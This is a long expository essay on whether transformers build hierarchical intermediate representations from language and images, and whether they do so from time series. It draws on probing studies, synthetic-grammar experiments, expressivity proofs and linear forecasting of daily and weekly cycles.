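# Why transformers learn useful intermediate representations from language and images, and whether they do from time series

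## The argument and the terms it needs

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens into vectors and revises those vectors in a stack of layers. A token is the unit it processes: a piece of a word, a square of an image, or a stretch of a time series (numbers measured in order over time, such as hourly electricity demand). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Large language models and many image models are now transformers, and since about 2019 researchers have adapted them to forecast electricity load, road traffic and weather. The transformer soon replaced most recurrent networks in language, but researchers still disagree about whether it beats much simpler methods in forecasting.

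The usual explanation of its success is that its layers build up increasingly abstract descriptions of the input, and that engineers can train it in parallel on enormous datasets. As an argument about where transformers should help, this becomes:

1. Language and images have hierarchical structure: small units combine by rules into larger ones, as letters form words and words form phrases.
2. Stacked layers, trained on such data, learn the levels of the hierarchy as intermediate representations (the vectors a model holds between its first and last layers), and the model's accuracy comes from these.
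3. Learning them takes a great deal of data and computation, and parallel training makes that scale affordable.
4. So a domain that lacks the structure, or lacks the scale, should gain less from a transformer.

The idea that layers mirror a hierarchy in the data is older than the transformer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described an image network whose first layer detects edges, whose second detects arrangements of edges, and whose later layers assemble these into parts of objects and then whole objects, with no engineer designing the features. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends this idea to text, which divides into paragraphs, sentences, clauses, words and syllables. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) note that, for this reason, people commonly credit depth for deep learning's ability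 to learn hard tasks from limited examples. But training may not find the hierarchy. According to *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), depth helps only when each intermediate step exposes a signal that the next layer can detect.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that learned hierarchy accounts for most of the transformer's advantage. A transformer might do well on time series for another reason. For example, it computes new attention weights for every input, whereas a simple linear forecaster applies the same weights to every window of data. That could help even on series with no hierarchy.

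Pretraining on many series should close the gap if forecasters only lack data, but it will not supply a hierarchy that the series do not contain. Multiscale regularity, meaning a pattern present at several time scales at once, is easy to mistake for hierarchy. Electricity demand, for example, has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, but a forecaster can add a daily curve to a weekly one without having to build the week out of days the way a sentence is built out of phrases.

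### What one layer does

Suppose a transformer reads the sentence "The river bank flooded" and each word is one token. The first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector that the model learned for it during training. In the original transformer, this vector is 512 numbers long. At this point "bank" has the same vector as it would in a sentence about money. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model also adds to each vector a position encoding, which is another vector that depends only on the token's position.

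Attention then lets each token's vector take in content from the others. The model multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Packing these into matrices Q, K and V, with d_k for the length of a key, Vaswani and colleagues wrote the operation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For "bank", the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each of the four words and divides by √d_k. Suppose the scores are 0 for "The", 2 for "river", 1 for "bank" and 0 for "flooded". The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives weights of about 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. The output for "bank" is the sum of the four value vectors, weighted by those numbers, so most of it comes from "river". Each layer of the original transformer ran eight of these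 operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joined the results.

The model does not replace the old vector for "bank" with this output. It adds the two together, which is the residual addition, and rescales the sum. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward network expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and maps the result back to 512. Another residual addition completes the layer. The next layer starts from a vector for "bank" that already reflects the river, so it can combine "flooded" with the riverside meaning of "bank". The part of the original model that processes the input has six of these layers. This design allows a model to combine words into phrases and phrases into clauses, but only experiments can show whether a trained model does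 so.

Forecasting means predicting the next values of a series from a window of past ones, such as the next 96 hours of electricity demand from the previous 336 hourly readings (two weeks). Forecasts are usually scored by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, a forecaster that splits the window into patches of 16 consecutive values and treats each patch as one token. A new patch starts every 8 hours, so each overlaps the next by half. This gives 41 patches, and the model adds one more by repeating the last reading eight times at the end of the window, for 42 tokens in total, compared with 21 if the patches did not overlap.

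PatchTST has no vocabulary of patches to look vectors up in, so it multiplies a patch's 16 readings by a learned matrix. Each number in the resulting embedding is a weighted sum of 16 hours of demand. The model then adds a position vector, and from there the steps are the same as for the sentence. The patch three places back covers the same hours on the previous day, and the patch 21 places back covers the same hours a week earlier, so the model could learn to give those positions more attention weight. After the last layer, the model joins all 42 vectors end to end, and a single linear map turns them into the 96 forecast values.

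### Why parallel training matters, and what it leaves unexplained

A recurrent network carries a running summary of the sequence, called a hidden state, and computes each state from the previous state and the current input: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). A sequence of T tokens therefore takes T successive steps. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the network can compute all the embeddings at once but must compute the hidden states one by one, however many processors are available.

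A transformer layer has no such chain. It computes every position from the previous layer's output, so the number of successive steps depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the text. During training the whole passage is available, so the model can predict every next token in it simultaneously. A mask sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero, which stops any position from copying the token it is meant to predict. This advantage is limited to training, because a model writing new text still has to produce tokens in order, each depending on those before it.

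Attention compares every pair of positions, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. With one token per hour, the two-week window would need 112,896 weights in each head, compared with 1,764 for the 42 patches. On a dataset of 862 traffic series, Nie and colleagues cut running time from 10,040 seconds to 464 by patching. For text, even with this quadratic growth, the larger of the 2017 translation models used about a sixth of the arithmetic that Google's earlier system had needed and scored higher on English to French. It trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

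This explains why transformers are fast and could therefore be scaled up, but not what their layers learn. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer language models on the same billion-word text. In all three, the embedding layer captured the forms of words, the lower layers captured local syntax, and the upper layers captured longer-range relations such as which noun a pronoun refers to. The transformer and the convolutional network ran three to five times faster than the recurrent one, but the recurrent one gave the best results on the four language tasks tested. These models were small by present standards, but the same layered order appeared even without attention or parallel processing.

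Parallel training is no longer unique to transformers. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treated a recurrent network's whole chain of hidden states as one system of equations and solved it by Newton's method, which starts from a guess for every state and corrects all of them together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step computation. Their recurrent models with about 7 billion parameters reached perplexities of 9.16 and 9.19, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). They had to simplify the recurrence so that each component of the hidden state evolves on its own and later layers mix the components. A dissertation, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), develops related methods that need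 on the order of (log T)² successive steps for a sequence of length T, instead of T steps. Parallelism explains why transformers were the first to train on such enormous datasets, but it gives no reason to think that other networks would learn less at the same scale.

### Probes and ablations

To find out what a layer holds, researchers most often train a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen property from the layer's vectors while the network itself stays unchanged. For example, they might train a linear classifier to tell nouns from verbs using the third layer's vectors. The probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One useful comparison is a probe trained on a network with random weights, because probes can recover a surprising amount even from those.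 Another is the same probe retrained on shuffled labels. If it still does well, it is memorising words, and its original score is weak evidence about the network.

A probe's score also depends on where in the layer the probe is placed. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models, reading up to eight points inside each layer. The output of the final layer, where probes are usually placed, was often not the best point, and in vision models the best point scored as much as 10 percentage points higher. A weak score at one point is therefore poor evidence that a property is absent.

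A deeper limit, which Belinkov stresses, is that a probe can find information the network never uses. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

Ablation addresses this by removing or neutralising part of a model to see what the part contributes. A researcher can train a new model without the part to test whether the task requires it, or disable the part in a finished model to test whether that model relies on it. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, took the second approach with a one-layer PatchTST, setting the activations inside its feed-forward network to zero at test time. Error rose in 28 of 32 combinations of dataset and forecast length, and the median change was an increase of 6.8%.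 The MSE rose from 0.130 to 0.302 for electricity demand 96 hours ahead, but fell by 6.6% for exchange rates 192 days ahead. So the feed-forward network usually mattered to the forecast, though the experiment doesn't show what it held.

The replacement value also affects the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to treat it as a neutral state for a component. Some researchers instead use the component's average output or its output on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the constant that minimizes the model's error, because an unusual value can disrupt the rest of the model and add error beyond that caused by losing the component's information. Zero ablation can therefore easily make a component look more important than it is.

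### When an intermediate representation is useful

Philosophers have worked on a stricter version of this question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but someone who could use it only to soak up spilled milk would not be using it as a map.

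A shorter test is enough to compare language models with forecasters. An intermediate representation is useful if a simple probe can read information from it, the model's output depends on that information, and the information is harder to read from the raw input. To test for dependence, a researcher has to change the vectors along the directions the probe reads and check whether the forecast changes to match. Disabling a whole component, as in the feed-forward experiment, is not specific enough to show this.

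People tend to skip comparing a model's representations with its raw input, and this comparison may matter most for time series. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing cannot add information, but it can make information easier to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted document and its plain version carry the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version.

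Their remedy is to train one probe on a baseline, such as the embedding, and another on the baseline together with the layer's vectors, and to credit the layer only with the second probe's improvement over the first. This changed a finding about RoBERTa, a twelve-layer language model. Ordinary probing had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Accounting for the baseline showed that this fading affects only the information already available from the embedding, while the information added by the layers lasts much deeper into the network.

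The same comparison applies to a forecasting model. Suppose a probe can read the average demand of the last 24 hours from a middle layer, and the forecast depends on that average. A linear probe on the raw readings would also recover it exactly, because it is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the layer has added nothing. The hour at which demand peaked yesterday is a better candidate for a useful intermediate representation because no weighted sum of the readings gives it, though neither quantity is abstract in the way a grammatical role is.

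### The dispute over forecasting

The argument came into dispute when Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that one-layer linear models matched or beat the leading transformer forecasters on standard benchmarks. These linear models predict each future value as a weighted sum of past ones, and have no intermediate layers in which to build a hierarchy. Zeng and colleagues argued that single readings lack the meaning that words have, and that order is what matters in a series, but attention preserves it poorly. Within months, Nie and colleagues responded with PatchTST, a transformer that beat the best-known linear model, DLinear, on most datasets. But in 2025, Liang, Zhu and Sun still wrote in *Why Attention Fails* that many studies find no clear advantage for transformers in forecasting, despite their strength in language and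 vision.

A transformer might fail to beat a linear model because the series have no hierarchy, each token carries too little information, or the training set is small, and benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish these causes. Theorists work on the first possibility by proving when depth helps and by training networks on artificial grammars whose hierarchy they know in advance. Others measure the input directly. Yu, Maddix and colleagues, in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, report that embedded patches, unlike embedded words, concentrate in a small number of directions. Ablations test which parts of a forecaster its predictions depend on, and probes of its middle layers can be compared with similar work on language and vision models. Speech and physical signals are a useful check because they are also measurements over time, but some of them have hierarchical structure. Large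 pretrained forecasters help test the effect of scale, since their training data is much larger than any single benchmark.

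## What theory and artificial grammars show about depth and hierarchy

With real text, nobody knows the true tree structure of a sentence or the lowest possible prediction error. To test whether depth helps with hierarchy, researchers therefore write a set of rules, generate strings from them, and train networks on the strings alone. Because they know how each string was generated, they can check how much of that structure a network recovered, in which layer, and from how many examples.

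### Context-free grammars

The rules usually form a context-free grammar. Its terminals are the tokens that appear in the final string, and its nonterminals are hidden symbols that stand for larger units. Each production rule replaces one hidden symbol with a sequence of symbols. A toy grammar for English might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb", and "noun phrase" with "article, noun". Generation begins with a start symbol and applies rules until only tokens remain. The steps form a tree with the string's tokens as its leaves. In the probabilistic version, each rule has a probability.

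"Context-free" means that a rule applies to a symbol regardless of the symbols around it. The tokens under a hidden symbol therefore depend on the rest of the string only through that symbol. For example, once a reader of the toy language knows that the first words form a noun phrase, the particular words don't help predict the verb.

Because of this independence, a learner can predict the last token of a string from a small number of symbols, which Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) counted in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*. If every rule produces s symbols and the tree has L levels, the string has s^L tokens, but only (s − 1)L + 1 symbols matter for the prediction, most of them hidden. With two symbols per rule and ten levels, that is 11 symbols instead of a context of 1,023 tokens.

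### Counting strings in the random hierarchy model

General grammars are hard to analyse, so in 2023 Cagnetta and colleagues used a simpler family, the random hierarchy model. Every string has a tree of the same shape. A class label at the top produces a short sequence of hidden symbols, each of these produces a sequence one level down, and the bottom level is the string. The researchers pick m rules at random for each symbol, all equally likely to be used. No two symbols can produce the same sequence, so the string determines its tree. The network has to predict the class from the string.

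A small grammar might have ten classes, ten hidden symbols and ten tokens. Each class has five rules that each produce a pair of hidden symbols, and each hidden symbol has five rules that each produce a pair of tokens. There are five possible pairs of hidden symbols for a class, and five possible pairs of tokens for each symbol in the pair, so a class can produce 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different strings of four tokens. The ten classes produce 1,250 strings from only 100 rules.

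A model that doesn't represent the hidden symbols has to learn the class of each of the 1,250 strings separately. If a model first learns which hidden symbol each of the 50 valid token pairs stands for, it can rewrite any string as a pair of hidden symbols. Only 50 of those symbol pairs are valid, so it then has to learn just 50 classes, for a total of 100 facts. Each fact applies to many strings, since each token pair opens about 25 of them.

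Two levels make for a modest saving. With more levels, the number of strings per class grows as m^((d − 1)/(s − 1)), where d is the length of the string, while the number of rules grows by the same amount with each level. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed a number of examples proportional to n_c·m^L, where n_c is the number of classes. For the grammar above, extended to more levels, the counts are:

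| Levels | Tokens per string | Rules | Possible strings | n_c·m^L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 3 | 8 | 150 | 781,250 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 16 | 200 | about 305 billion | 6,250 |

The last column gives the scaling, not an exact requirement. The experiments behind it used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, and fully connected networks, both with more layers than the tree had levels. Two-layer networks needed far more examples. On two-level strings, the number they needed rose in proportion to the number of possible strings, which grows exponentially with string length.

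The networks can find the hidden symbols because token pairs that stand for the same symbol occur equally often in any given class. In a small training set, sampling noise hides this pattern. It becomes detectable at about n_c·m^L examples, the training-set size at which the deep networks began to succeed. To test whether the networks grouped these pairs, the researchers swapped them for one another and measured how much the second layer's vectors changed. The swaps stopped changing the vectors at the same size.

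Depth was not enough by itself, though. Deep networks needed exponentially many examples when training left their internal features nearly fixed, even if their architecture matched the tree. The choice of rules matters too. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, point out that tuning the rules to remove the correlations between short groups of tokens and the class makes learning long strings virtually impossible. The hierarchy is still there, but its lower levels no longer help predict the class.

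### What transformers recover from a known tree

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) runs the corresponding experiment on transformers. The grammar is a binary tree with four levels, so each string has 16 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of four symbols. A filter cuts the tree at a chosen level. Above the cut, each symbol depends only on the root, so only tokens within the same small block share a hierarchy. With the filter at its strongest, the tokens are related only through the root.

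Since the researchers knew the rules, they could use belief propagation, an exact algorithm, to compute the best possible prediction for any missing symbol. They trained transformers with four layers and one attention head per layer either to name the root or to fill in one masked token. Given enough data, the transformers matched the algorithm's accuracy on both tasks, and their predicted probabilities came close to the exact ones. Training for the masked-token task used up to 262,144 strings out of about 4.3 billion possible ones.

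The strongest evidence that the transformers approximated belief propagation came from testing them on data that differed from their training data. When the researchers trained a transformer on the full tree and tested it on filtered strings, its accuracy dropped to exactly the level that belief propagation reaches when it wrongly assumes the full tree. A network that had only memorised good answers would have little reason to make the same errors.

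The transformers learned the tree from the bottom up. In the masked task, accuracy rose in steps, and early in training the predictions resembled those of an algorithm that accounts only for links between neighbouring tokens. Later the predictions matched versions of the algorithm that include more and more of the upper levels. The layers of the finished network followed the same order, with attention mostly linking neighbours in the early layers and spanning larger blocks in later ones. Probes trained to identify a token's ancestors from each layer's vectors did well up to the tree level with the same number as the layer, and worse above it.

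These probes were small two-layer networks, which could have done some of the computation themselves. But every probe had the same 16,384 labelled examples, so the differences between layers must come from the transformer. The order also held when the researchers trained the probes on only the first and last tokens of each string, though accuracy fell.

In the filtered-data controls, stacked attention layers did not produce a hierarchy when the data lacked one. When trained on strings with no hierarchy between root and tokens, the same four-layer transformer developed nearly uniform attention with no visible structure. When the model was trained on a partly filtered tree, probes could recover only the ancestors below the cut.

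Layers correspond to levels one-to-one less exactly than the probing results suggest. Transformers with three layers needed about as much data as those with four, and only the single-layer version was clearly inefficient. Layers were also harder to match to levels in the root-naming task, where the network could spread information over all 16 positions. The main results come from one randomly drawn grammar, although others gave the same qualitative pattern.

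### Transformers against convolutional networks

In 2025 experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and four-layer convolutional networks to predict the last token of 16-token strings from the random hierarchy model, which generates purely hierarchical data. Both learned the hierarchy in stages, starting with the nearest tokens, but the convolutional networks improved much faster. This is evidence against hierarchy as the explanation for why transformers do well, since they should then do especially well on such data.

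The researchers had predicted this from the correlations in the data, which weaken by a constant factor with each step through the tree. A learner recovers a level once its correlations rise above sampling noise. Writing v for the vocabulary size and f for the share of possible token pairs that the rules use, they derived the number of examples needed to recover hidden structure up to level ℓ:

$$P_\ell^{\text{transformer}} \simeq \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}, \qquad P_\ell^{\text{conv}} \simeq \frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f}$$

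The formulas agree at the first level and then diverge. With four rules per symbol, the transformer needs four times as many examples as the convolutional network to reach the second level and 16 times as many to reach the third. The convolutional network needs fewer because the rules are the same at every position and it reuses its filters everywhere. Once it has learned to recognise a hidden symbol near the end of the string, it can recognise that symbol anywhere. It can then relate the last token to hidden symbols, which are closer to that token in the tree than the raw tokens the transformer has to use.

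For a grammar with 16 symbols and four rules per symbol, the theory also predicts that the excess error (the part above the unavoidable minimum) falls as one over the square root of the number of examples for the transformer, and as one over the number of examples for the convolutional network. Halving the excess error would therefore take four times as much data for the transformer and twice as much for the convolutional network. The measured learning curves followed both predictions.

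To test whether reusing the filters was the cause, the researchers trained networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position. These learned as fast as the convolutional networks for the first two stages, then slowed to the transformer's rate.

The comparison favours the convolutional network in one respect, because its filters were exactly as wide as the grammar's rules. The transformers also had no feed-forward networks. Cagnetta and colleagues suggested that attention might do better on trees of varying shape, where a fixed filter does not line up with the units.

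Parley and colleagues then tested grammars of that kind. Their rules produce either two or three symbols, so a three-level tree gives strings of 8 to 27 tokens, and the network must work out where each unit begins and ends. The same tokens can also fit more than one rule, as happens in English when a reader takes "the complex houses" for a noun phrase and then discovers that "houses" is the verb. The researchers predicted that the data needed would grow only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules, provided the network has at least as many layers as the tree has levels. Learning curves for transformers and two kinds of convolutional network all fitted the prediction.

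Attention still gave no advantage. On three-level trees, a network with filters built for the two rule lengths needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell in between. The task was to name the root, so the results might differ for next-token prediction. The researchers proved that a clustering algorithm recovers the rules, but they only infer from the matching learning curves that networks trained by gradient descent do something similar.

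Depth and learned features help networks learn hierarchical data. Transformers can use both, but so can other deep networks, often with less training data. This weakens the idea that hierarchy explains why transformers in particular succeed in language, but not the case for deep networks in general.

### When a second layer helps

The most direct test of whether depth matters is to train two networks that differ only in depth on the same grammar. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, November 2026) reports such comparisons. Its grammars have two levels and produce four-token strings, and the network predicts the fourth token from the first three. A parameter, β, sets how many rules each symbol effectively uses. When β is low, the grammar is dense, and the number of usable rules grows with the vocabulary. Above β = 2, the grammar is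 sparse, and each symbol effectively uses a handful of rules regardless of vocabulary size.

Two-layer transformers learned the two kinds of grammar on different schedules. On a dense grammar (β = 1.2), the network first learned to use the third token, which shares a parent with the fourth. It then made no progress until training time had increased roughly a thousandfold, when it learned to use the other two tokens. The first stage took time proportional to the vocabulary size, and the second took time proportional to its cube. On a sparse grammar (β = 6), the network learned everything in a single stage, in time proportional to roughly the square root of the vocabulary size. The hierarchy cannot account for all of this difference in speed, because one-level grammars also took longer to learn when they were dense.

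In the paired runs, one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on identical sets of rules. At β = 2, on the border between the two regimes, they performed alike at first, but then the one-layer network stopped improving while the two-layer network reached the lowest possible error. At β = 6, the two were indistinguishable throughout training.

The early tokens were informative in the sparse grammar too, and they mattered even more relative to the third token than in the dense grammar. One layer was still enough, perhaps because the sparse grammar produces few strings. If each symbol had only one rule, a vocabulary of 48 symbols would give at most 48 different strings, and a network could memorize them without working out the hidden symbols. Depth helps when the rules combine to produce more strings than a network can usefully learn one at a time.

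The evidence here is thin. The β = 2 pairs used a smaller model than the β = 6 pairs, so the two regimes differ in model size as well as sparsity, and the researchers ran no pairs on the densest grammar. But the difference in model size doesn't affect comparisons within each regime, which have six or eight repetitions at every vocabulary size.

### What the proofs establish

Experiments on small grammars leave open whether a transformer of reasonable size can represent deeper ones. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, proved that it can for certain grammars with d levels, using d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers. Each block combines the symbols of one level into those of the next. After any valid opening of a sentence, the transformer can keep the total probability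 of words that cannot come next below any chosen threshold. A finite-state machine, which tracks its place in the sentence with a flat list of states, would need a number of states that grows exponentially with d.

The theorem requires that no symbol can contain itself, so clauses can be nested only to a fixed depth. All the rules for a given symbol must have the same length. The attention weights depend only on position, not on content, so attention acts as a fixed filter. The number of neurons grows with the number of different tree shapes, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the bound loose for real collections of parsed sentences.

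The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, and it does not rule out a shallower transformer doing as well. Its criterion covers only which words are possible, not how likely each one is. For evidence on learning, Nandakumar and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained 12-layer transformers on deeply nested grammars with more than 10^80 valid strings of up to 729 tokens. The trained models generated valid strings almost perfectly, and linear probes could recover the grammars' hidden symbols from their final layers.

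Other theorems show how hidden symbols help a model that cannot look back over the whole text. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies strings produced by a tree in which each symbol passes a noisy version of its value to its children. In one version, the symbols are colours and each child must differ from its parent. If each symbol has enough children relative to the number of colours, the colours at the bottom usually determine all those above them. The paper proves that a generator that works in blocks and looks back only at the previous block almost always ends up with a string that no valid tree could have produced, even though each block is valid on its own.

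A generator of this kind needs a context proportional to the length n of the string to match the true distribution. If it can also write notes to itself, a memory proportional to log n is enough to match the distribution exactly, because the notes only need to record the symbols on the path from the root to the current position and some of their siblings.

Experiments with trained transformers supported this. On strings of 4,096 colours, transformers with small contexts and no notes almost never produced a valid result, while those with notes almost always did. In a second language, with strings of 6,561 tokens, a transformer with notes closely reproduced the overall statistics using a context of only 64 tokens.

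The lower bound is proved for an idealised generator that produces a whole block at a time, although the token-by-token transformers behaved much as it predicts. The researchers also wrote the notes into the training data, so the models did not have to discover which symbols were worth recording. The result concerns memory, not the number of layers, but it explains why a hidden symbol is useful to represent, since it summarises everything beneath it in the tree.

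### From artificial grammars to text and images

Most of these grammars make assumptions that natural language violates. The trees have a uniform depth, while a real sentence can contain a one-word subject beside a long relative clause. The rules are random, and many of the experiments used strings of fewer than 30 tokens. Real data may also fit several explanations. Cagnetta and colleagues cite studies in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical rule, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one. A network that can learn a hierarchy may therefore not use one when something simpler also works.

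One link to real text comes from its statistics. In hierarchical grammars, the uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the context length, and this pattern also appears in natural text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured that decay in Wikipedia articles and in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. If uncertainty falls with exponent γ and correlation with exponent β (a different quantity from the sparsity parameter above), the excess error of a language model trained on P tokens should fall as

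$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The exponent γ was about 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Two standard transformer designs, trained from scratch on each collection, improved at close to the predicted rate. The underlying idea, that more data lets a model use more distant tokens, comes from the grammar experiments.

This is stronger evidence for the account of learning than for the hierarchy. The formula contains no tree, and a source without grammatical units could have the same two exponents. For example, random noise with long memory also has correlations that fade as a power of distance. The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns whatever lies within its usable context, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. That would be a reason to use deep networks on real text, but these experiments did not test it directly.

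A more direct approach is to impose a tree structure on real text and see how well it fits. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (November 2026) did this in *What's in a Tree?* with "tree-grams", models that merge neighbouring tokens in pairs, layer by layer, and learn what the merged symbols represent. They trained these on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, with contexts of up to 32 tokens, and compared them with transformers of one to twelve layers that had the same number of parameters.

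For contexts of up to about eight tokens, the tree-grams' predictions were as close to optimal as could be measured, and better than those of the shallow transformers. For longer contexts, deep transformers were better. Widening the tree-grams narrowed the gap, and Das and colleagues say poor optimisation might explain some of it. So a tree of merges models short stretches of text well, but no one has shown that it is enough for longer ones.

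The shape of the tree hardly mattered, since seven different arrangements reached nearly the same error. When the researchers let the model choose among 36,720 arrangements for 32-token windows, it settled on a small number of them, but which ones depended on the random seed. If the phrase structure of English determined the choice, different runs should have agreed. The result is easier to explain if the benefit comes from combining tokens step by step and depends little on grammatical phrases. Das and colleagues decline to interpret the trees linguistically.

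The support is more indirect for images. Cagnetta and colleagues motivated the random hierarchy model partly by the way edges make up parts and parts make up objects in pictures. They noted that later layers of trained image networks react less to small distortions of the picture, much as layers in their own experiments stopped reacting to swapped token pairs. But their model puts each part in a fixed place, whereas a face can appear anywhere in a photograph. It also starts from a small set of discrete symbols, while an image patch is a block of continuous values. The counting argument carries over only if the first layers can sort patches into a limited number of kinds, such as edges at different angles, that later layers can combine.

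## Which multiscale patterns in numbers need a hierarchy

Grammars contain hidden symbols, and a network predicts better once it represents them. Hourly electricity demand also has patterns at several time scales, but it may have no hidden symbols. Some multiscale series are sums of cycles, such as a daily curve added to a weekly one, and a weighted sum of past readings can predict them without any intermediate concept. In other series, a slow process changes what a fast one does, and a fixed weighted sum fails.

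### A sum of cycles obeys a linear rule

Suppose demand follows one smooth daily cycle, x_t = A cos(ωt + φ). Here A is the height of the cycle, φ sets when it peaks, and ω is the angle it advances each hour, which is 2π/24 for a 24-hour period. By a standard trigonometric identity, cos(θ + ω) + cos(θ − ω) = 2cos(ω)cos(θ). Taking θ as the cycle's angle at hour t − 1 and multiplying by A gives

$$x_t = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$$

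The two weights (1.9319 and −1 for a daily cycle) don't depend on the cycle's height or peak time, so the same weights predict the next value of any cycle with that period.

To add a second cycle, write B for the operation of stepping back one hour, so that the rule becomes (1 − 2cos(ω)B + B²)x_t = 0. Applying the daily version of this operation to a sum of a daily and a weekly cycle removes the daily cycle and leaves another weekly one. Applying the weekly version then removes that too. With a = 2cos(2π/24) ≈ 1.9319 and b = 2cos(2π/168) ≈ 1.9986, multiplying out the two operations gives

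$$x_t = (a+b)\,x_{t-1} - (ab+2)\,x_{t-2} + (a+b)\,x_{t-3} - x_{t-4}$$

$$x_t \approx 3.9305\,x_{t-1} - 5.8610\,x_{t-2} + 3.9305\,x_{t-3} - x_{t-4}$$

For example, if both cycles have height 1 and peak at hour 0, the readings from hour −2 to hour 1 are 1.8632, 1.9652, 2 and 1.9652. The rule predicts 1.8632 for hour 2, which is correct. Each additional cycle requires two more past values, so a linear rule on 2K past values can predict a sum of K cycles. A constant base level requires one more.

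Real daily demand may have a steep morning rise and two peaks instead of following a smooth wave. But a week has 168 hours, a multiple of 24, so the sum of any curve that repeats daily and any curve that repeats weekly satisfies x_t = x_{t−168}. A forecaster can therefore copy the reading from the same hour last week without representing a day or a week. The one-layer linear models that Zeng and colleagues tested can express this rule if their input window is long enough to include that reading.

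### What noise changes

The four-value rule is exact only for data without noise. If each reading contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the rule multiplies that noise by its large weights. The noise in the forecast then has a variance of 3.9305² + 5.8610² + 3.9305² + 1² ≈ 66 and a standard deviation of about 8 units, compared with 1 unit for a forecast that copies last week's reading.

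A forecaster that knows the two periods can do much better by fitting the height and peak time of each cycle to a two-week window of 336 readings. The noise in its forecast has a standard deviation of √(4/336), or about 0.11 units. The forecast is still a weighted sum of past readings, with a weight of (2/336)(cos(2πj/24) + cos(2πj/168)) on the reading from j hours ago. So when the readings are noisy, the forecaster needs a longer window with many small weights, but it can stay linear.

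Estimating the weights from data is harder, because short rules are very sensitive to small errors. With the coefficients rounded to four decimals, as above, the four-value rule continues a straight line instead of a weekly cycle, because the two are almost indistinguishable from one hour to the next. Its daily cycle also lasts about 23.8 hours instead of 24.

Statisticians study such errors through a rule's characteristic roots, numbers that describe the patterns it can continue. A root of size 1 gives a lasting cycle, a smaller root gives a pattern that fades, and a larger one gives a pattern that grows. According to *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* (2025), these roots govern a linear forecaster's long-term behaviour. Noise in the training data creates spurious roots, which take disproportionately large amounts of data to suppress. The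 paper's two remedies, limiting the rank of the weight matrix and removing the unwanted roots during training, both keep the model linear.

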